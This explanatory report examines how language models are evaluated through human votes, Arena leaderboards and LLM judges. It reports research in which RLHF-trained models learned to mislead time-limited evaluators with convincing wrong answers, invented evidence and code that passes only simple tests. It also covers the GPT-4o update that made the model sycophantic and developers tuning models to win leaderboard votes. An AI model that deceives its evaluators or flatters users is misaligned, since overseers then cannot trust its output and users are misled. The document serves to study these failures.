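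The researchers offer a similar explanation for the Claude models' unusually high ranking in data processing. When asked to explain the votes, a language model consistently attributed Claude's wins to correctness and precision with structured data. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics result, because the researchers told the model which response had won and asked it why, without requiring it to establish that the response was correct. The rankings for web page design and simple factual questions also differed from the overall ranking, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.76 respectively.

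### Three explanations for a wrong choice

People may vote for a wrong answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong, because they could check but do not, or because they value something else about it more than correctness. Better tools or more time might help people who cannot tell, but people who do not bother to check need a reason to do so. Those who see the error and still prefer the answer have not made a mistake, but their votes are not evidence that the answer is correct.

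Jung and colleagues found that voters made wrong choices on complex formulas and on precise calculations such as discounts. A complex formula may be too hard for many voters, but anyone with a calculator can work out a discount, so inability is a less likely explanation for those errors. Votes do not show whether a voter tried to work out the answer, so experiments with known errors are more informative.

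### Errors that people cannot find

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models by reinforcement learning. They then gave people a short time to look for errors and judge the models' answers from before and after the training.

In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

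| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that people had judged correct | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers that Arena voters would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. After one version of the reading training, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

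Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Lack of effort therefore does not explain the decline. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, an evaluator could only search parts of a passage for supporting evidence, and the trained models had become better at supplying convincing quotations and statistics, some of them invented.

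In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely even more on their tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

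Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut each passage to about 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. The training therefore rewarded the model for sounding right and gave it little chance to learn to answer correctly. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

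Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes, but restored the passages and used a newer model with step-by-step reasoning. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other reading experiment.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

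The critique is a strong reason not to treat the reading result as typical of training on human feedback, but it casts less doubt on the programming result. Although the software cut off about 30% of the programming problem descriptions, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on feedback can in principle reward misleading people. Hurried evaluators who were paid to find errors accepted between 30% and 70% of the models' wrong answers, whatever led the models to write them.

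### Errors that people do not look for

In other experiments, people had the means to check but seem to have made little use of them. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A separate group marked whether each text had any of ten types of error.

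The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less. These estimates depend on the errors the second group noticed, and a further experiment showed that crowdworkers miss most factual errors.

For that experiment, the models received hidden instructions to answer in different styles, including cautious and authoritative ones. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers themselves carefully checked about 60 of the answers in each style. The rates below exclude refusals.

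| Style | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate for ordinary answers and less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones. The samples are too small to show that authoritative answers contained more errors, but the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is too wide to be due to chance. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error.

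Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two answers for every type of error. Few could have looked up much in that time, even though many facts were easy to find.

Hosking and colleagues also asked the people who had marked errors for an overall rating. These ratings followed the errors more closely than ratings from people who had only rated quality. This suggests that people care more about errors once they have looked for them, though they may also have wanted their ratings to match the errors they had just marked.

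Later work confirmed that people miss factual errors even when the answers are otherwise similar. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had one model write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. In one pair, the altered answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys instead of eight. Three people without special expertise judged every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, so they chose the altered answer in about 19% of all cases. Because the same model wrote both answers and the researchers avoided changing the style, a reasonable preference for other qualities can explain few of those choices.

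People may also accept what looks like evidence without examining it. For about 800 conversations in *Search Arena*, a language model compared each claim with the web page cited for it and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations with each label to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes.

Voters as a group rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. An answer that led its rival by one standard deviation in either kind would win about 57% of votes if the two were otherwise equal. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been more thorough in other ways.

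A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence that citations themselves affect people's judgement. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated each answer. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although relevant links increased trust more. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

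Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but they checked links on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. They gave lower ratings to the answers whose links they checked. Seeing the links may have lowered their confidence, or they may have checked links on answers they already doubted.

The usual tests of attention would not catch this behaviour, because they use off-topic answers, which take much less effort to notice than a wrong date. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran a voting site for four days, both online and at a conference on language models. It included comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of the 102. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people likewise marked down answers to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time.

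*RSI Arena* also discarded votes from people who voted too quickly to have read both answers, and all votes from browsers that mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 passed, as did 1,319 of 1,444 in a later two-day round. A reading-time rule removes the most careless votes, but a person can read both answers in full without checking either.

### Preferring a flawed answer for good reasons

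Some votes for wrong answers may be sensible. Suppose a student asks how to solve an equation. One answer explains the method clearly but makes a mistake in the last line, and the other gives only the correct number. The student could notice the mistake and still reasonably vote for the explanation. But they might also vote for it without noticing the mistake, then copy the wrong number into their homework.

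There is good evidence that voters value qualities other than correctness in ways that suit the question. In *Search Arena*, longer answers tended to win, but the effect was less than half as strong for simple factual questions as it was overall. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 54% of votes on factual questions and 58% on all questions. Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer votes. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet and had more recent information, which is compatible with caring about accuracy.

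A preference for confident answers is harder to defend. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. A clear recommendation can be more useful than a hesitant one, and better answers may deserve to sound more confident. But confidence also made people less likely to report factual errors, so at least part of its appeal probably depended on errors they missed.

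None of these studies pointed out a specific mistake to voters and asked them to choose again, so they cannot show how many people would knowingly keep a wrong answer. The closest evidence is from the MT-Bench labellers, who were willing to change about a third of the choices that GPT-4 disagreed with. Many of those disagreements were about general quality rather than a definite error, and people might change their minds more often if they learned that a number was wrong.

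### When expertise, time and tools help

Expertise helps most when it covers the question itself. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, reviewed 133 votes from the scientific community and judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9%) wrong. A vote counted as wrong if most reviewers would probably disagree with it, which is a looser standard than an answer key. General experience was not enough in Wen and colleagues' study, where programmers who knew Python well still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

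More time helps if people can use it to examine the evidence. The answer key for the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers could answer the questions that evaluators got wrong in three minutes. But spending longer on a judgement does not always improve it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people assessed outputs of deliberately varied quality. Comparing two outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes and identified the better one more reliably than scoring with a detailed list of criteria, which took 4.73 minutes.

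In those comparisons, voters preferred the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, or 16.9 points above chance. The researchers estimated that about 66% of that advantage was associated with length. Without that portion, the rate would be about 56%. The better outputs may have been longer because they contained more useful material, in which case voters were right to prefer them. But where bad answers are just as long, the same voters might do little better than chance.

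Tools can help catch errors that people would miss. Findeis and colleagues tested this by giving language models fact-checking tools. With a simple instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o chose the more accurate of two factual answers 63% of the time. A system that looked up each claim on the web raised this to 81%, above the 77% that people achieved when they did not call a tie. With a more detailed instruction, GPT-4o reached 78% without search, and looking up the claims added only two points. On some easy programming tasks, the tools reduced accuracy by up to nine points.

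A tool also has to check the right thing. The evaluators in the programming experiment could run any program they were judging, but only on the tests they thought of. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

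## Llama 4, GPT-4o and the effects of optimising for approval

Developers can also see how people vote, and a high place on Arena is good publicity. In April 2025, Meta and OpenAI were both criticised for models they had adjusted in ways that won approval, from Arena's voters in Meta's case and from ChatGPT's users in OpenAI's.

On 5 April Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited the 1417 points that "an experimental chat version" had scored on LMArena, as the site was then called. That score put the experimental version in second place. The downloadable version ranked only 32nd a week after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

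Arena responded on 8 April with a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to test the downloadable version. The battles showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Meta had called this version experimental, but few readers would have realised that its score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

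The experimental version of Maverick ranked 2nd in people's preferences and the released version 32nd, though the two presumably shared much of their training. The lower rank does not mean that the released model was poor. The Decoder pointed out that Arena scores were often close together, and that some older models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used Anthropic model. The released Maverick also scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Artificial Analysis's index of seven tests. It is also unclear from the votes whether the experimental version was less accurate.

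Arena promised to update its policy. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires developers that launch a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the version on the site is identical to the one they release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

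OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the buttons useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

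A small change in the weighting of signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.63. If the thumbs signal's weight rises to three-tenths and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.64.

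Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used the model, and these users seemed to like it. The company's standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat also looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results than to a vague warning from a few experts, and launched the new version.

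OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It said it would allow behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to give the expert testers' impressions more weight.

The expert testers and the users in the A/B test were both giving human judgements, so the disagreement was between two groups of people, not between people and an answer key. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the model ought to behave and discourages sycophancy, while the users had only the answers in front of them. OpenAI gave no figures from the test and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that signal.

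### How selection weakens a proxy

Votes and thumbs-up ratings are proxies for quality, which is harder to measure. A proxy can work much less well on models that were chosen for their proxy scores than on other models.

The common-ability model used earlier to compare votes with tests can show why. It treats a language model's preference score as the sum of its ability and everything else that wins votes, such as charm. If a developer picks the variant with the highest score, ability and everything else contribute to its expected lead over the average variant in proportion to their variances. In the mixed group, ability had a standard deviation of 3 and everything else a standard deviation of 1, so ability accounts for nine-tenths of the lead. Variants of one model share nearly all their training, so their abilities might have a standard deviation of only 0.2. If everything else still has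 a standard deviation of 1, ability accounts for 0.04/1.04 of the lead, or about 4%, and the developer has selected mostly for charm.

Training a model on approval can have a larger effect than using approval to choose among finished models, because training keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises approval. If agreeable answers are easier to learn than correct ones, much of the gain in approval may come from agreeableness. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, for example, approval rose while correctness barely changed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

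Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants inflates the score even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten variants with the same true score, and the errors in their measured scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The chance that all ten errors fall below a given level is the chance that one does, raised to the tenth power. This equals one half when the chance for one is 0.933, which corresponds to 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of the ten errors therefore has a median of 1.50 standard deviations and an average of 1.54.

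A score with a margin of error of 20 points has a standard deviation of about 10, so the highest-scoring of the ten variants should score about 15 points above its true level. With 27 variants, the expected gain is about 20 points. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate, since four times as many votes halve the error. A 15-point advantage raises the expected share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

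### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Such selection was possible on Arena because developers could test models anonymously before release and publish only the results they wanted. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared in the same month as the two episodes, audits this practice and how Arena distributes its data. It covers 243 models and about two million battles. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that users saw one of those models less often than its rivals.

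The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main text leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta's 27 were all tested in the run-up to Llama 4, and it had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories and concluded that Arena had told only some developers that they could test privately. They called this an undisclosed policy.

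LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The LMSYS (2024) policy page did mention "preview testing" of models. But LMArena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that developers could not easily have learned this from the old one. LMArena added the statement to its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) in May.

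The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing helps. The researchers simulated a developer that tests many variants and keeps the best. They gave one estimate of about 100 points gained from 10 variants and another of about 50 points from 20. The first implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, which made the result irrelevant to Arena. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

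Arena's estimate is plausible for equally good variants. A score based on 3,000 votes against equal opponents has an error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 such scores should be about 14 points too high. But real variants also differ in how much voters like them. Suppose these true differences and the error in the scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten variants will then score about 22 points above average, with 11 points due to luck and 11 due to voters' real preference for it. Scoring it again with new votes would remove only the 11 points due to luck.

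LMArena welcomed the second kind of gain, arguing that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". This defence is fair if the best model is the one people prefer, but weaker if readers use the ranking to judge accuracy, because the variant voters like most may be no more accurate than the others.

The researchers also tried the strategy on Arena itself. They entered the same Cohere model twice, and four other models ranked between its two scores. The gap was within the margin of error, as Arena replied, but a developer who publishes the higher score exploits such chance differences. The higher of the two scores should be about 6 points above the model's true level on average. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though their margins of error overlapped slightly.

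### Unequal data and the 112% gain

A developer whose models appear in many battles sees many of the prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said it did so to give users a better experience.

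LMArena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, putting the figure at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh, Nan and colleagues' paper gives fully open-source models a share of 8.9% and counts models that release only their weights separately. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%. The team's later slides for the NeurIPS conference still gave proprietary developers a share of 61.4%.

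Access to prompts can help a developer because some prompts recur. Of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena battles. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts.

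| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%, which became one of the paper's best-known numbers. LMArena objected that the experiment could not support a claim about Arena because Arena-Hard involves no human votes.

The objection is sound, because the 98.6% correlation with Arena that the researchers used to justify Arena-Hard was measured on models not trained for this experiment. Training on Arena data could raise a model's scores from the judge more than its ratings from voters, and the correlation would not reveal this. The experiment does show that training on data like Arena's can greatly improve results on a benchmark built from Arena's prompts. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the models did not gain general knowledge,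 but their answers may still have become more useful. MMLU scores had also failed to reflect most of the difference between LLaMA and Vicuna.

The researchers' last complaint was about models that Arena had stopped showing to users. They counted 205 such models, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is removed before users turn to the second kind, B's score reflects its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly, and since June 2025 it has kept a public list of them.

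LMArena did not adopt the main recommendation, to publish every score, including those of private variants. Instead, its May 2025 policy marked a released model's score as provisional if the site had tested more than ten variants at the same time, until the model had received 2,000 new votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a "preliminary" label has applied since September to any model first tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants. LMArena defends private testing by arguing that companies test many variants anyway, and that testing them on its site lets the public influence which ones go ahead. New votes largely correct for the luck involved in selecting a high-scoring variant, but they don't remove any advantage the variant gained by suiting voters' tastes.

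### What style control can remove

Arena's main defence against that kind of advantage is style control, which it introduced in August 2024. It works much like the length correction in AlpacaEval, but on people's votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's founders added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of A beating B becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄).

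As before, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. The *z* terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two counts and put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before scaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The *g* terms are the weights that best explain the votes. Fitting them with the strengths gives an estimate of how each model would do if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponents'.

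Length had the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answers are longer by one unit on the common scale gets 56% of the votes, while an extra unit of lists gives a model 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

| Model | Rank, all prompts | With style control | Rank, hard prompts | With style control |
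|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Two small models fell a long way in the adjusted ranking. Two Claude models rose, which matched many users' impression that Claude deserved a higher place. LMSYS warned that the analysis was only observational and that a step-by-step explanation, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. The adjusted ranking seems to have been the default by August 2025, since Arena announced an exception for its search leaderboard, where style had different effects.

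Style control only removes the effects of features that someone has counted. Suppose two models answer the jacket question in one plain sentence of equal length, so all four *z* terms are zero. The first confidently gives the price as $44, and the second correctly gives $48. If the voter believes the first model, the vote still counts as evidence of that model's strength. A model that regularly wins votes with convincing mistakes will keep its high score after the adjustment.

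Adding a term for confidence would not solve this, because a confident answer can be right or wrong. The regression would need a term for whether each answer is correct, which somebody would first have to check. This matters because people may forgive a false statement more readily than an awkward one. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave judges deliberately flawed answers, and the judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

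With style control, the experimental Llama 4 fell only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd. Its remaining appeal may have come from features that style control did not account for, such as its tone, or from more helpful answers.

Later that April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tried to account for tone as well. It added the number of emojis and used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the formula also included length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, about an eighth of the weight for length. The weight for emojis was slightly negative, so the emojis themselves probably did little for Llama 4. Its experimental version still lost places under the new adjustment, as did Grok-3, while Claude 3.7 rose.

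A label for an answer's tone doesn't show whether the answer is correct. One of the post's sample answers concerns a girl named Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The chatbot remarks that the user didn't need to mention that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. The answer is labelled "negative" because of its tone, and would have received the same label if the number had been right.

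### Whether people rate sycophantic answers as better

A cheerful tone is also different from sycophancy, since a chatbot can warmly tell somebody they are wrong. Arena's tone results are therefore weak evidence of whether people reward agreement. OpenAI's A/B test can't isolate the effect of agreement either, because the versions it compared differed in several ways.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the question more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released in October 2025. In two preregistered experiments, 1,604 people received either sycophantic or less agreeable responses about conflicts with other people. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic responses rated them higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also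 became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

If the same holds in ordinary use, users' ratings of such conversations will accurately measure their satisfaction but not the damage to the relationship. Collecting more votes or banning private variants would not fix this. The finding may apply less to Arena, where many prompts are about code or general knowledge and give a model little opportunity to take the user's side.

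### Gaming an answer key

Answer keys reward flattery less, but developers can exploit them too, most obviously by training a model on the test questions. After the Llama 4 launch, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's report on the interview, notes that LeCun had played almost no part in the company's language models since the first Llama. Both statements could be true, because a company can pick the best variant for each test without training on the questions.

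Picking the best of several variants inflates exam results just as it inflates Arena scores. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model that would get 70% right in the long run has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If ten such variants had independent results, the best would score about 77% on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right.

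Scores on a test with an answer key can also depend on how strict the grader is about the format of answers. Artificial Analysis at first gave Llama 4 no credit for some multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When Artificial Analysis began to accept them, its index score for Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two released models, rose from 36 to 43, and its score for Llama 4 Maverick rose from 49 to 50.

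## Language-model judges on questions with a right answer

A language model can recognise the same answer in many forms, so it can easily replace a program that rejects "The best answer is A" because of its wording. Judging whether A is correct without an answer key is harder. Developers often use LLM judges for this too, but these judges became accepted mainly because they agreed with people. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on questions with a right answer, because people also miss many errors.

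Zheng and colleagues warned of the problem in the 2023 paper where they reported GPT-4's 85% agreement with human voters. They had GPT-4 compare answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. They counted a trial as a failure if GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers | 14 |
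| Solve the problem, then compare the answers | 6 |
| Compare the answers with a reference solution | 3 |

One of the failures was on an elementary problem that GPT-4 solved when the researchers posed it separately. Even when GPT-4 had to solve a problem before judging, it often repeated a mistake from the answers it was judging. The remedy was to give it a reference solution that it had written before it was given the other answers, which works only for problems the judge can solve. The test was tiny and the model is long obsolete, but the results show that a judge can accept a wrong answer to a problem it is able to solve.

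### JudgeBench

A larger test of judges needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be right. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built 350 such pairs from existing tests: 154 on university-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers each question several times.
2. An answer key or test suite marks every answer.
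3. The researchers drop questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
4. For each remaining question, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.
5. The judge compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time.

One model wrote both answers, so their styles are similar and favouring a particular model does not help a judge choose between them. The questions are also difficult but not impossible for GPT-4o, so its wrong answers tend to be plausible.

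Tan and colleagues chose not to use human votes as labels. They argue that crowdworkers can judge style well enough, but that on a difficult proof or program they may pick whichever answer is longer or looks more plausible. They think a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the reply "1+1=2" is true but should not beat the incorrect reply "Barcelona", which at least attempts an answer.

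The scores below are for different models using Arena-Hard's instructions for judges.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Programming | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

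Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. A judge that flipped a coin for every comparison would pick the correct answer in both orders for only 25% of pairs. A judge that preferred the same answer in both orders, but for reasons unrelated to correctness, would score 50%. GPT-4o was therefore not merely guessing, but it still failed on 43% of pairs.

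Eight judges that other researchers had trained for the task, on people's preferences or GPT-4's verdicts, scored only 13% to 40%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies. Most of the eight were also built on small, early models, which may explain much of their weakness. Training on preferences did not always hurt, since reward models scored 59% to 64%. One built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for Llama itself as a judge. Part of that advantage comes from scoring each answer separately, which means the order of the answers cannot change the verdict.

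The two highest scores in the table belong to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers added o3-mini in early 2025, and leading models have improved greatly since, so the judges of late 2026 would probably score higher. But the pairs contain mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024, and a judge that can spot those may still miss the mistakes of newer models. On 270 new pairs that Tan and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell to 44.8%, from 64.3% on the original pairs. GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%, so Claude had particular trouble with its own mistakes.

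### Questions that the judge cannot answer

When Tan and colleagues had models solve the JudgeBench questions themselves, the models scored about the same as they did as judges, even though checking an answer should be easier than finding one, especially with only two to choose from. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The scores differed more within subjects. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems but judged 75% correctly, while Claude solved 88% of the programming problems and judged only 64% correctly. Mistakes in mathematics seem to be easier to spot than bugs in code.

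White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) avoided LLM judges in their benchmark, *LiveBench*, by including only questions with an objectively correct answer. They object that LLM judges favour their own answers and long ones, and make mistakes on hard questions. For example, GPT-4 marked a correct C++ program as wrong when it judged Arena-Hard. In a preliminary experiment with logic puzzles and competition mathematics, they found evidence that models that struggled to answer a question also struggled to tell whether a given answer was right, though they say the results are not definitive.

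The LiveBench paper reports that two versions of GPT-4 did much better on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LiveBench, and attributes this to the judge's bias. Because LiveBench uses only questions with a right answer, it cannot include requests such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii.

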